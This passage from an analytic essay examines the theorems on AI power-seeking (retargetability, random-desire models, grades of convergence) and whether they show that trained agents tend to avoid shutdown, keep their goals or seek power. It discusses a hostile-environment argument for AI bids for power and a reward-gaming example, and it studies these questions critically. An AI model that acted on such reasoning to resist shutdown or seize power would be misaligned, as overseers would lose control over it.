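Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to non-uniform bases in which every option in B is at least as probable as every option in A. The beginners' base doesn't meet this condition. The tendency can hold without it, as in the top-tenth case, but the top-half case shows that the condition can't simply be dropped.

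So the proof covers a version of quantilising that lacks the feature meant to make it safe, which in Taylor's proposal is a base that makes dangerous actions rare. Carey tested quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations. If B contains the outcomes that require unusual power, a base built from ordinary human behaviour may well favour A. In that case the theorem doesn't apply, and whether the agent tends towards B depends on the base and on q.

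### Counting and competence

The generalisation removes the assumption of optimal choice. A minimiser tends to survive because there are two fruits and one ghost, and because its decision rule treats all outcomes alike apart from their utilities, not because it is skilled at getting what it values.

The theorem requires no good judgement from the agent, but C builds in considerable ability to carry out a choice. All these rules assume that the agent can bring about whichever option it picks, which for Pac-Man means getting past the ghost to the fruit. An agent that can't do this has only death in its option set, so it can't choose anything in B, however it ranks the outcomes.

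The theorem on EU-determined rules drops the assumption that the agent is optimal, but it still counts utility functions just as the 2021 theorem did. It doesn't settle how likely an agent, optimal or not, is to have each of those functions.

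## Does counting parameter settings still assume that goals are drawn at random?

The theorem counts parameters, and a forecast about an AI system needs a probability. Getting from one to the other takes three steps:

1. In every orbit, at least n parameters favour B for each one that favours A.
2. Some process gives the actual system its parameter. An engineer may write a reward function, or someone may roll a die.
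3. So the system's parameter probably favours B.

The theorem proves step 1 for n-retargetable procedures, and hardly anyone would dispute step 2. But step 3 doesn't follow from them, because it depends on what the process is like, which the theorem doesn't describe.

Turner and Tadepalli mostly keep to step 1. For example, they speculate that advanced reinforcement learning will train power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function. But they also write that their results suggest "trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world" past a certain level of capability. This claim is about the agents people will actually train, so it needs step 3.

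### When the odds follow from the count

Step 3 holds, apart from a complication about ties, if the process is permutation-invariant, which means that it gives a parameter and all its permuted variants the same probability. (If Θ excludes some variants, the process only has to be even among the ones that remain.) Take an orbit in which a parameters favour A and b favour B, and let w be the probability of each member. The process then produces an A-favouring member of this orbit with probability aw and a B-favouring one with probability bw. The theorem gives b ≥ na, so bw ≥ naw. Adding up all the orbits gives

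P(the parameter favours B) ≥ n × P(the parameter favours A).

The odds are at least n to 1. For example, if someone sets the six-number Pac-Man procedure by rolling a fair die, Pac-Man survives with probability 5/6.

Utilities can be any real numbers, so each single utility function may have probability zero, in which case summing their probabilities doesn't work. A step in the appendix of paulom's post *Natural Abstraction* avoids this problem. Under a permutation-invariant distribution, replacing a quantity's value at each parameter with its average over that parameter's orbit doesn't change its expected value. Let the quantity be 1 where the parameter favours B, −n where it favours A, and 0 where it ties. If an orbit has m members, of which a favour A and b favour B, the quantity's average over the orbit is (b − na)/m, which is never negative. Its expected value, P(favours B) − n × P(favours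 A), is therefore not negative either.

A permutation-invariant process doesn't have to be uniform. It could use the numbers 10, 5 and 0 in 99 per cent of cases and 1,000, 3 and 2 in the rest, as long as it shuffles them before assigning them to the outcomes. Survival would still be optimal two times in three. The definition of a "randomly generated" utility function in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* likewise explicitly requires symmetry but doesn't require a uniform distribution.

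For an arbitrary process, step 3 fails. The counterexample takes two lines:

- The six-number procedure is 5-retargetable from A to B and picks A only at setting 1.
- The operator always chooses setting 1, so the probability of B is 0.

If an operator chooses setting 1 with probability 1 − p and one of the others with probability p, B has probability p. Steps 1 and 2 are therefore compatible with any probability of B from 0 to 1, despite the five-to-one majority.

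Counting distributions instead of parameters, as the 2021 theorem does, still assumes that goals are drawn at random. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives the example of a distribution that is certain to reward one particular state and no other. In Pac-Man its orbit has three members, one for each outcome, and two of them favour survival. To conclude that an engineer's reward function probably favours survival too, we have to treat the three distributions as equally likely. That amounts to drawing the goal from a permutation-invariant process that rewards each outcome with probability 1/3.

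### What every symmetric distribution agrees on

*Natural Abstraction* argues that, for an agent produced by some training procedure, the probabilities that matter are the ones we would assign to its possible utility functions given that procedure. We don't know those probabilities yet, so Paulom looks for conclusions that hold for a whole class of distributions.

The class depends on which group of permutations, G, we choose. A group is a set of permutations that contains every combination of its members and the reverse of each. A distribution is G-invariant if no permutation in G changes any of its probabilities. G can contain all the permutations or only a few, and the fewer it contains, the less we have to assume about the process.

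We can compare A and B by totals, as in paulom's revised definition of "most", by summing f(A | θ′) and f(B | θ′) separately over each orbit under G. B's total is at least as large as A's in every orbit exactly when B's expected value is at least as large as A's under every G-invariant distribution.

Suppose first that B's average is at least as large as A's on every orbit. Under a G-invariant distribution, we can again replace f(A | θ) and f(B | θ) with their averages over θ's orbit, so B's expected value is also at least as large as A's. Conversely, suppose that A has the larger total in some orbit. The distribution that spreads all the probability evenly over that orbit is G-invariant and gives A the larger expected value, so the G-invariant distributions don't all rank B at least as high as A. Paulom states the result for ways an agent can summarise its surroundings, but adds that the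 same reformulation would work for power-seeking in general.

Comparing totals therefore gives exactly the preferences that all G-invariant distributions share, while counting wins does not. Under an even draw, the earlier three-setting procedure gets a B-favouring parameter two times in three, yet it usually picks A. So even for a symmetric process, the count isn't enough to support step 3 if that step means that the *system* will probably choose B. For EU-determined rules, the totals do support that conclusion, as long as the copies don't overlap. In that case, a Boltzmann-rational agent whose utility function comes from a permutation-invariant process is at least n times as likely to choose an option in B as one in A.

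Ties are another reason the count isn't a forecast. In *Natural Abstraction*'s version of the n-to-1 result, under every permutation-invariant distribution, the probability that B contains an optimal option and A doesn't is at least n times the probability of the reverse. Suppose a process gives every outcome a utility of 0 in 98 per cent of cases, and shuffles utilities of 10, 5 and 0 among the outcomes in the other 2 per cent. This process is permutation-invariant, because swapping equal utilities changes nothing. A fruit is optimal and the ghost isn't in about 1.3 per cent of cases, and the reverse is true in about 0.7 per cent. These odds are two to one, as the result requires, but in 98 per cent of cases death is as good as survival. Paulom gives an extreme version of this example, in which the agent is always indifferent, to show that symmetry alone can't guarantee more.

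Some conclusions need very little symmetry. In Pac-Man, let G contain only the swap of ghost and cherry and the permutation that changes nothing. Each orbit then has at most two members, and if death is the only optimal outcome in one, the cherry is the only optimal outcome in the other. Any process that is equally likely to produce either member of an orbit therefore makes survival at least as likely as death to be the only optimal choice, however it treats the apple. But this symmetry no longer guarantees odds of two to one, because the odds are even if the process always gives the apple the lowest number.

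### Symmetric instead of uniform

This improves on assuming that goals are uniformly random. The process can produce large utilities more often than small ones, and it can make some orbits more likely than others by any margin. The utilities of different outcomes can depend on one another. The only part of the assumption that remains is that what an outcome is must not affect which utility it gets.

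Critics reject the symmetry assumption because they expect designers and training to push high values towards some outcomes and away from others, and a process that does this isn't symmetric. Weakening "uniform" to "symmetric" doesn't address this objection, since it removes only assumptions that few critics objected to.

One could defend symmetry as a description of our ignorance rather than of what engineers do. If we know nothing that favours one variant over another, we should give them equal probability, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who has studied how often randomly chosen desires would make power-seeking rational, asks critics of his set-up which distribution they would use instead. That's a fair question, because "likely" has no meaning without a distribution. But it supports a symmetric one only if we really are that ignorant,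 and we aren't if we know that an engineer wrote a reward for staying alive.

Moving from goals to parameters makes symmetry harder to defend in one respect. In the 2021 theorem, the parameter was the goal the agent pursued. Nobody sets a trained system's goal directly, so one could argue that we can't predict which goal training will produce, and that a symmetric distribution fairly summarises our uncertainty. In the generalised theorem, the parameter can be the reward function, which engineers write deliberately and which is about the least random part of the process. Some other inputs to training are drawn at random, such as a neural network's starting weights. But applying the theorem to those would require permutations of the random numbers that turn every start leading to outcome A into a start leading to outcome B, and there's no obvious reason such permutations would exist.

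### An agent that wants to shut down

Thorstad puts the objection in terms of a particular agent in the 2021 paper's environment, which has two rooms and a permanent shutdown. The agent shuts itself down. It values shutdown at 3, the two inner positions on the left at 2 each, the two inner positions on the right at 1 each, and everywhere else at 0. In the order shutdown, starting point, left room, right room, its values are (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1).

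Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a position on the right gives (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3), and the agent enters the right room. Swapping it with a position on the left gives (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1), and the agent enters the left room. Only one rearrangement in eight leaves the 3 on shutdown, and shutdown is the single best place for a far-sighted agent to end up in about a fifth of all rearrangements. The agent therefore shuts down even though a large majority of the orbit favors other outcomes.

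Thorstad calls talk of permuted values "motivationally inert", meaning that the fact that most rearrangements of the agent's values would favour staying on does not affect its decision.

Thorstad considers whether a defender might instead mean that the agent is lucky to want shutdown, because slightly different design or training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. If so, we should expect many of the agents we train to avoid shutdown. He replies that the 2021 model can't support this claim, since it doesn't represent training or the learning of values. He also doubts that the claim is true of agents that can learn values reasonably well.

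Thorstad's example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Some people may have had such values, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have been one of them if he had been born to other parents and raised differently. Adding more crimes to the example increases the share of possible arrangements of the numbers that rank a crime highest, but it doesn't make Thorstad more likely to become a criminal. Suppose he values helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at 1, −100, −150 and −500. These four numbers have 24 arrangements, and 18 of them rank some crime highest. With ten crimes, ten-elevenths of the arrangements would.

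In terms of the three steps, Thorstad accepts the count but denies that the process is symmetric. The example is convincing because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. Upbringing, law and sympathy all discourage robbery, however many kinds of robbery there are. The example shows that the count can't replace knowledge of the process, but not that the process that produces AI systems is asymmetric in the same way.

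Thorstad bases this on what AI systems can learn. He writes that a superintelligent agent wouldn't need anything close to perfect moral learning or training data to conclude that removing itself is better than disempowering humanity. Earlier in the paper, he describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that training on human text favours some goals over others, but it mainly shows that the model knows what people would want. A person can know that robbery is wrong and still rob, so Thorstad's argument also requires training to shape what an agent pursues.

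He also says the point holds particularly when the alternatives to shutdown involve grievous harm to humanity, but in the theorem they only involve staying in operation. Moral learning gives an agent little reason to prefer shutdown to useful work, and developers don't want it to, because a system that switched itself off at every opportunity would be worthless. If B only means staying switched on, training may well be biased towards B, and the conclusion of step 3 could be true for reasons unrelated to counting.

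### Does the objection reach retargetability?

Thorstad criticises the 2021 theorem, but he writes that many of his remarks should generalise to the theorems that extend it, including Turner and Tadepalli's. His point about a single agent carries over almost unchanged. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to AI systems and relies on the power-seeking theorems for support, concedes that although retargetability widens the class of decision rules covered, "tends to" still refers to orbits of objectives and not to facts about any fixed agent.

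The word "motivationally" fits less well, since the parameter of a retargetable procedure doesn't have to represent anyone's values. An oven, for example, has no motives. Suppose it has six settings, and only one bakes bread without burning it. Swapping that setting with any of the others ruins the loaf, so the oven is 5-retargetable from baked to burnt. But bakers burn very little bread, because they don't choose the setting at random, so the count fails to predict burnt bread. The objection therefore still applies after the generalisation, but it is now based on how people choose parameters rather than on what goes on inside an agent.

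Thorstad denies that his own values could easily have been different. This denial of luck is weaker for retargetable procedures, whose parameters often could have been. He would have needed different genes or a very different childhood to have the swapped values in the street example, whereas someone can swap a parameter by turning a knob or typing other numbers into a reward function. But step 3 needs a claim about what is probable, and a parameter setting that could easily have been chosen may still have been unlikely, as the oven's other settings are.

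### How much the replies recover

The theorem doesn't depend on any single probability distribution, which makes it somewhat useful for forecasting. Every permutation-invariant process gives odds of at least n to 1, so two people can accept those odds even if they disagree about how large or how varied the rewards will be. They do need to agree that the process is symmetric, which Thorstad disputes.

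The tendency also holds in every orbit, which matters more in practice. Suppose an engineer writes a table of rewards that makes a robot switch itself off after finishing a job, and a software bug then shuffles the table. If n is 99 and there are no ties, the shuffled table favours staying on at least 99 times in 100, whatever numbers the engineer wrote. No choice of numbers would have made the robot safe against the bug, so step 3 is sound for mistakes of this kind.

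Most known mistakes with rewards are not of this kind. Thorstad recounts an example from the research literature in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Its reward function was close to the right one, not a shuffled version of it, and went wrong in a particular direction because the researchers had rewarded what the agent could see instead of the state of the plants. The reply establishes that designers have to choose parameter settings deliberately, and that the consequences of a random error are serious, but not that their errors will be random.

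The best reply works only for the generalised theorem. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a training method is more useful when people can apply it to more tasks. Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for the opening state and 0 for everything else, any reasonable training method will teach it to stay put. If the opening state's reward is swapped with that of the state in which the player has beaten the game, a good enough method will teach the agent to win. Most methods at the time could not do this, and many researchers wanted one that could. Here the permuted parameter setting is one that somebody would actually ask for, and a training method that couldn't respond to it would be less useful.

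This answers Thorstad's doubt about whether the variants could easily have come about, at least for some of them, but it doesn't make the variants equally likely. A game with thousands of states has an enormous number of reward functions in each orbit, and most of them scatter high and low rewards over unrelated states in patterns nobody would request. Even if we restricted Θ to requests people might make, step 3 would still require the plausible requests in each orbit to be equally likely.

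Making the variants real also has a drawback, because once we know what people request, we can look at the requests directly. Suppose a thousand customers use the same training method, each with a different reward function, and nine hundred of them want jobs done that require a system to stay in operation. If the training works, about nine hundred of the systems will stay in operation long enough to do those jobs. This is a good reason to expect B, but it comes from what the customers want. If nine hundred had instead asked for systems that switch off at once, the orbits would be the same size and the forecast would be the opposite.

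## What follows when the distribution over goals is stated openly?

The retargetability theorem doesn't provide the probabilities that a forecast needs. Two philosophers instead assume that an agent's goals are random, define "random", and work out what a rational agent would probably do. They make this assumption to see how much follows from it, and neither argues that real AI systems get their goals this way.

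### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. A function D gives every possible world, meaning every way things might turn out, a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires, and Sia picks the act with the highest expected D. Gallow calls the desires "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for them meet three conditions:

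- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- At each world, a value of at least μ + x is as likely as a value of at most μ − x.
- Learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much Sia values the others.

For some results he also assumes that every world's value comes from the same normal distribution. Only this stronger set of assumptions guarantees permutation-invariance, because the three conditions alone allow some worlds' values to vary more than others'.

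Given any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Reflecting every value around μ, so that μ + 3 becomes μ − 3, reverses Sia's preference between the two acts, and the conditions make the reflected desires as likely as the originals. This argument resembles the one for retargetability, with a reflection in place of a permutation, but it applies where permutations don't help. Suppose Pac-Man must choose between certain death and a gamble that gives a cherry with probability 0.7 and an apple with probability 0.3. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, death is better in four of the six ways of assigning them to the three outcomes. With the mirror-image utilities 0, 1 and 10, death is better in two of the six, so each option is better in six of the twelve cases overall.

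Adding a second gamble with the odds reversed gives the earlier case in which B contains no copy of A, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If desires are sampled from a normal distribution, survival is better with a probability of about 57 per cent. If they are always 10, 9 and 0 in shuffled order, which is also a symmetric process, the probability is 33 per cent. Stating the distribution therefore produces a number, but that number depends heavily on the distribution chosen.

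### Leaving less to chance

Acts can differ in how likely they are to be the best once there are at least three of them. Suppose one act has a single certain result, another has two equally likely results, and another has four, and each leads to worlds that the others can't reach. If σ is the standard deviation of each world's value, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

σ × √(sum of the squared probabilities of its results).

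This gives σ for the certain act, about 0.71σ for the act with two results and 0.5σ for the act with four. An average over several worlds tends to be near the middle, so the certain act is the most likely to be best and also to be worst. The three acts are best with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent, which match the figures Gallow reports for his own illustration.

This bias is real but small. In a one-off decision, no act has more than a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, because the chosen act must beat every rival and an act beats any single rival with probability 1/2. If no two acts can lead to the same world, each of n acts also has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

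### Keeping desires and keeping options open

Larger biases appear when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia can keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It can reach three worlds: one where it keeps its desires and gets a, one where it keeps them and gets b, and one where it changes them and gets a. If the values of these worlds are independent and identically distributed, each is best with probability 1/3, so Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. The Pac-Man table has the same structure. Gallow expects the same effect in many other decisions, though not all.

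He gets a bias towards keeping options open in a similar way. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Under normal sampling, Sia waits on the first day with probability 9/10, because the best prize is equally likely to be any of the ten. The orbit count gives the same odds, nine to one.

Those odds require every prize's value to vary equally. Suppose Sia's feelings about the first prize are ten times as strong as its feelings about the others, but we don't know whether it likes or dislikes that prize. All three of Gallow's basic conditions still hold, but the chance that Sia takes the first prize rises from 10 to about 44 per cent. An agent might feel this way about being switched off if it cared much more about whether it kept running than about what it did afterwards. Being entirely ignorant of which way it leaned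 would not justify the nine-to-one odds.

A bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival either. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, the choice repeats. If the game stops after three rounds, there are four plans: play no rounds, or up to one, two or three. Three of the four begin with pulling the trigger, so if Sia is equally likely to settle on any plan, the probability of playing at least one round is 3/4.

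Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources, all of which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed as useful for most goals. An enhanced Sia might make choices that the present Sia can't foresee, so enhancement may even leave more to chance. He also doesn't think the biases he does find clearly favour eliminating humanity. Other agents tend to force decisions on one another, so a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices. He warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

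Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. In Gallow's model, however, Sia evaluates the change beforehand, by its present desires. If Sia prefers to keep those desires but changes them anyway, it picks an option with lower expected utility at the moment of choice. That looks like a failure by the standard of expected utility, so the objection seems stronger against the general claim that rational agents preserve their goals than against Gallow's model.

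### What independence leaves out

The most damaging criticism of Gallow's set-up came before publication, from readers of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he posted online in 2023. One commenter described a world in which an agent can either make small changes directly or first gain technology and resources that give it more control later. The commenter argued that most agents with random desires would start by gaining the technology and resources. Gallow answered that there are two opposing biases. Plans that begin by gaining power may be more numerous, but they may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

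The commenter replied by comparing a plan of a million small changes with a plan that first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Random desires are equally likely to favour either plan, but nearly all the best plans could still begin with the improvement. To remove both of Gallow's biases, the commenter proposed making every result certain and giving every first move the same number of follow-ups. In a small version of this setup, Sia has two moves and a dial that reads 0. Each move can raise the dial by 1, lower it by 1, or install an upgrade that makes the next move ten times as large. Three of the nine possible plans begin with the upgrade. If Sia's desires for the nine resulting histories are independent and identically distributed, Sia starts with the upgrade with probability 1/3, the same as for any other first move.

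Now suppose that Sia cares only about the final reading, and is equally likely to value every reading x at x or every reading x at −x. It always starts with the upgrade, because that lets it reach 10 or −10, while the other plans get no further than 2 or −2. The value of each reading still has an expectation of 0 and is still symmetric around 0, so independence is the only condition that fails.

Other commenters objected to the independence assumption because worlds that share features should get similar values. The example suggests that much of the usefulness of resources and technology comes from this similarity. They let an agent go further in whatever direction it prefers, which helps only if its desires have directions. Counting permutations doesn't capture this either, because each first move leaves exactly three final readings reachable. Here a more realistic assumption about goals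 makes seeking power more likely, whereas the random-goals objection usually suggests that real goals are more benign than random ones.

### Tarsney's grades of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney assumes less about the distribution. Besides symmetry, he requires that it rule out no region of possible utility functions and give probability zero to an agent that values all outcomes equally and so has, in effect, no goals. His agents maximise expected utility in finite decision trees and break ties at random.

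For Tarsney, a position in the tree gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries over the final outcomes. This doesn't require averaging over goals, as the 2021 definition of power does. He then defines three grades of instrumental convergence for a choice between two positions. Convergence is *weak* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strict* if it is more likely to, and *absolute* if it does so with probability 1. The claim has to hold for every distribution that meets his conditions. The grade depends on what "wider" means:

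| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest grade |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift its probabilities in any direction | Absolute |
| The same as in the first row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Weak |
| The same as in the second row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

For example, an agent might choose between a position that offers only a cherry and one that offers a cherry or an apple. If it never values the two equally and is equally likely to prefer either, it takes the larger menu with probability 3/4, because it always does so when it prefers the apple and does so half the time when it prefers the cherry. But if the choice is between an even lottery over three outcomes and the ability to raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2, every agent that isn't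 indifferent among the outcomes prefers the ability.

Gallow warned that some definitions make power trivially valuable, in the way that birthday candles are valuable if they are free. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent certain to prefer a more powerful position will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. He adds that survival usually counts as more powerful than death, since a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the lottery it would have got by dying. This treats being dead and being idle as the same outcome, although Gallow's Sia may care which one occurs. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation.

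### When power can't rank the options

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither position offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *all* positions can predict random agents' choices in even the weak sense. With three outcomes, his proof compares these two powers:

- **Eliminate:** remove one outcome and get an even lottery over the other two.
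- **Boost:** give one outcome a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each.

An agent with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 prefers to eliminate, which gives an expected utility of 1 instead of 4/5. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 prefers to boost, which gives 3/5 instead of 1/2. Tarsney distinguishes agents that are easy to please, which mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes, from agents that are hard to please, which mainly want a better chance of the few outcomes they like.

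Permuting the utilities can't settle whether eliminating is better. Both powers treat the three outcomes alike, so every utility function in an orbit gives the same preference, but that preference varies between orbits. If the utilities are 1, m and 0, eliminating is better whenever m is above 1/3. The answer therefore depends on how often the process produces each orbit, which symmetry doesn't determine.

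Stating the distribution explicitly lets us calculate the probability that a random agent eliminates. If each utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the middle value is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, and the probability is 2/3. If the utilities are drawn from an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones rare, the probability is 1/2. Both distributions are symmetric between outcomes.

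Tarsney deliberately doesn't choose a distribution over goals. His results cover far more distributions than Gallow's percentages do, but they give no sizes except for the absolute grade. Both philosophers assume agents that maximise expected utility, whereas Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers satisficers and minimisers.

### Close to absolute power

The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could get almost anything it wanted. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position gives an agent higher expected utility, whether that agent is easy or hard to please. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so a position close to absolute power is nearly as attractive.

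An agent may want such a position and still not try to get it. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and that a bid for absolute power brings the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the agent values its present prospects at v, it makes the bid when p is greater than v. An agent at v = 0.1 will try with a 15 per cent chance of success, while one at v = 0.9 needs better than 90 per cent. So unless success is nearly certain, we need to know an agent's goals to predict whether it will try. Tarsney accordingly expects his results to be much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking it has significant downsides. He also points out, correctly, that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us, but that figure would have to describe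 the agent people actually build.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, suggest adding assumptions about the environment instead. They accept that Gallow's results weaken some traditional arguments, at least if we know nothing about an AI system's goals. But people might constantly replace AI systems with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. In the terms above, such treatment lowers v, so more agents would gamble even when p is small. They need only a modest effect, because they use the argument to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

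Thorstad concludes more broadly from Gallow that arguments for power-seeking need substantive premises about the agents, including their architecture, capacity to learn and training. The hostile-environment argument needs some of these too, since replacing a system with a better model lowers its v only if it cares about being replaced, or about work that its successor won't finish.

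## How far do the results depend on the choice of outcomes and permutations?

Every orbit so far started from a fixed list of outcomes, such as a ghost, a cherry and an apple. In real situations, someone has to decide what counts as one outcome, and that decision determines which permutations exist and how large n is. Assuming a symmetric distribution still requires this decision, because a distribution can only be symmetric over a particular list.

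Turner and Tadepalli describe the game *Montezuma's Revenge* in three ways. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. At each step the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. The game begins in a room with one key.

### First moves, final screens and items

For the first move alone, A is "down", which takes the player down a ladder, and B is the other four moves. The parameter gives each move a reward, and the procedure picks the move with the highest reward. If that move is down, swapping its reward with another move's makes the procedure pick the other move. Each of the four possible swaps gives the highest reward to a different move, so no two of them can produce the same rewards, and n = 4.

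Suppose the parameter gives a reward to every screen the game can display, and the procedure reaches the highest-reward screen it can at step 1,000. Let B be the screens it can reach at that step only by leaving the first room, and A the other screens it can reach. Each screen is a sure outcome, so n is again the size of B divided by the size of A, rounded down. With 100 screens in A and 10,050 in B, n would be 100. Turner and Tadepalli don't estimate the actual value of n, but they argue that B is far larger than A, because a player who leaves can see other rooms and produce more combinations of score and inventory.

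A player might also leave the room, come back and finish on a screen that was available all along. The count puts that screen in A, so it can only understate the tendency to leave. Two screens that differ only in the score count as two outcomes, so hiding the score could change n considerably without changing the temple or its traps.

The third description uses items, so the parameter is a list of four weights, one for each kind of item, and the reward is the total weight of whatever the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing. If every weight is negative, finishing with nothing is best, but most of the screens that show an empty inventory can be reached only by leaving, so a procedure that picks among them at random will usually leave.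 Staying can therefore be more likely than leaving only if the key has the highest weight. Swapping the key's weight with the sword's, the torch's or the amulet's then makes the player leave for a different item each time, so n = 3.

The counts of screens and items give different odds for leaving the first room because each is a minimum for a different kind of parameter. If a process is equally likely to produce any rearrangement of the item weights, the weights will favour leaving at least three times as often as staying. If it shuffles the rewards of individual screens, the odds may be hundreds to one. We can't tell which figure to use if we know only that the player's goal is "random".

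### When only "down" is safe

The choice of description can even reverse the result. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player dies unless the first move is down. A procedure that is retargetable over first moves tends to pick another move and die, whereas one that is retargetable over final outcomes tends to pick down, because nearly all the outcomes it could aim for require staying alive.

A three-move version of the game shows how much the numbers can change. Any first move except down leads to the same death screen, whatever buttons the player presses afterwards. After down, each of the 25 combinations of the next two moves leads to a different final screen. The table shows how often survival is best for a maximiser whose utilities are all different.

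| What has its own utility | Outcomes with survival | Outcomes with death | Share of each orbit that favours survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each first move | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Each final screen | 25 | 1 | 96% |
| Being alive or dead | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Each full record of screens and moves | 25 | 100 | 20% |

The last row reflects Turner's point about goals that depend on everything an agent sees and does. A dead player can still press buttons in any order, so each first move leads to the same number of full records, and four of the five first moves are fatal. If goals depend only on what appears on the screen, all those deaths count as a single outcome and the tendency to survive returns. Turner therefore described instrumental convergence as nonexistent for goals over full records and strong for goals over sequences of observations. He called it moderate for goals over single states, because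 there are far fewer states than sequences.

### Matching the description to the procedure

The two halves of the reversal concern different procedures, so they don't contradict each other. In the three-move game, a maximiser with rewards for final screens isn't retargetable from down to the other moves. Down can lead to 25 final screens, while the other moves lead only to death, so no permutation turns every reward function that favours down into one that favours death. Once we specify which parameters someone sets and how the procedure uses them, the theorem can't support both tendencies.

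Turner and Tadepalli also give a reason to care more about final outcomes than about actions. They suggest that retargetability over actions seems less concerning, but also less useful in practice. This is plausible, because someone who buys a cleaning robot wants a clean floor and doesn't mind which wheel turns first. We should therefore expect people to build systems that respond to rewards for results. But a result can still be defined by the final screen, the agent's inventory or simply whether the agent is alive, so this reason narrows the choice of outcomes but doesn't settle it.

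### Rewards built from features

Engineers rarely write a separate reward for every possible state. They usually reward features, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored, so states with the same features get the same reward. Turner found that whether a tendency over states carries over to rewards of this kind depends on whether the features respect the environment's symmetry.

In Turner's example, an agent can go left, where there are two resting places and the only shape is a triangle, or right, where there are three resting places and the shapes are a circle and a star. If every resting place has its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that going right is at least as good as going left for at least half of the reward functions in each orbit. If rewards depend only on shape, the guarantee rises to two-thirds, because the triangle's weight can be swapped with either the circle's or the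 star's. Shape works as a feature here because swapping two resting places and then reading their shapes gives the same result as reading the shapes and then swapping them.

Permuting the weights in a reward function may not reverse the agent's preference. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, with weights a and b. Going left ends at (−1, −1) and going right ends at (1, 1), so left is worth −(a + b) and right is worth a + b. Swapping a and b changes neither total. If the weights are −1 and −2, left is better in both orders, and extra resting places on the right at (2, 2) and (3, 3) would be even worse than (1, 1). Reversing the signs of both weights would make right better, much as Gallow's reflection reverses a preference, but a permutation only reorders the weights. In a different layout, where going up leads to (0, 1) and going right leads to places that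 include (1, 0), swapping the weights does turn a preference for up into a preference for right.

In some orbits, every permutation of the reward leads to the same behavior. Turner considers a version of the strategy game *StarCraft II* in which the reward is a weighted sum of the resources a player holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a capable player gathers that resource and has to survive to do so. If all the weights are negative, the player throws its resources away and has no further reason to avoid losing. Permuting negative weights never produces a positive one, so whether the system tends to survive depends on whether anyone would choose all-negative weights, which can't be determined by counting permutations.

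When rewards can depend only on features, Θ is usually not closed under permutation. Suppose an engineer assigns item weights in *Montezuma's Revenge*, giving the key 5 and each of the other three items −1. Swapping the first room's screen rewards with those of a block of screens elsewhere gives a reward function that no item weights could produce, because two screens with the same inventory could now have different rewards. The theorem requires the permuted parameter to be in Θ, so this swap doesn't qualify. The engineer can use n = 3, from the items, but not the much larger n from the screens. Turner and Tadepalli say that the reward functions behind the larger n would typically look like "random noise" to a human.

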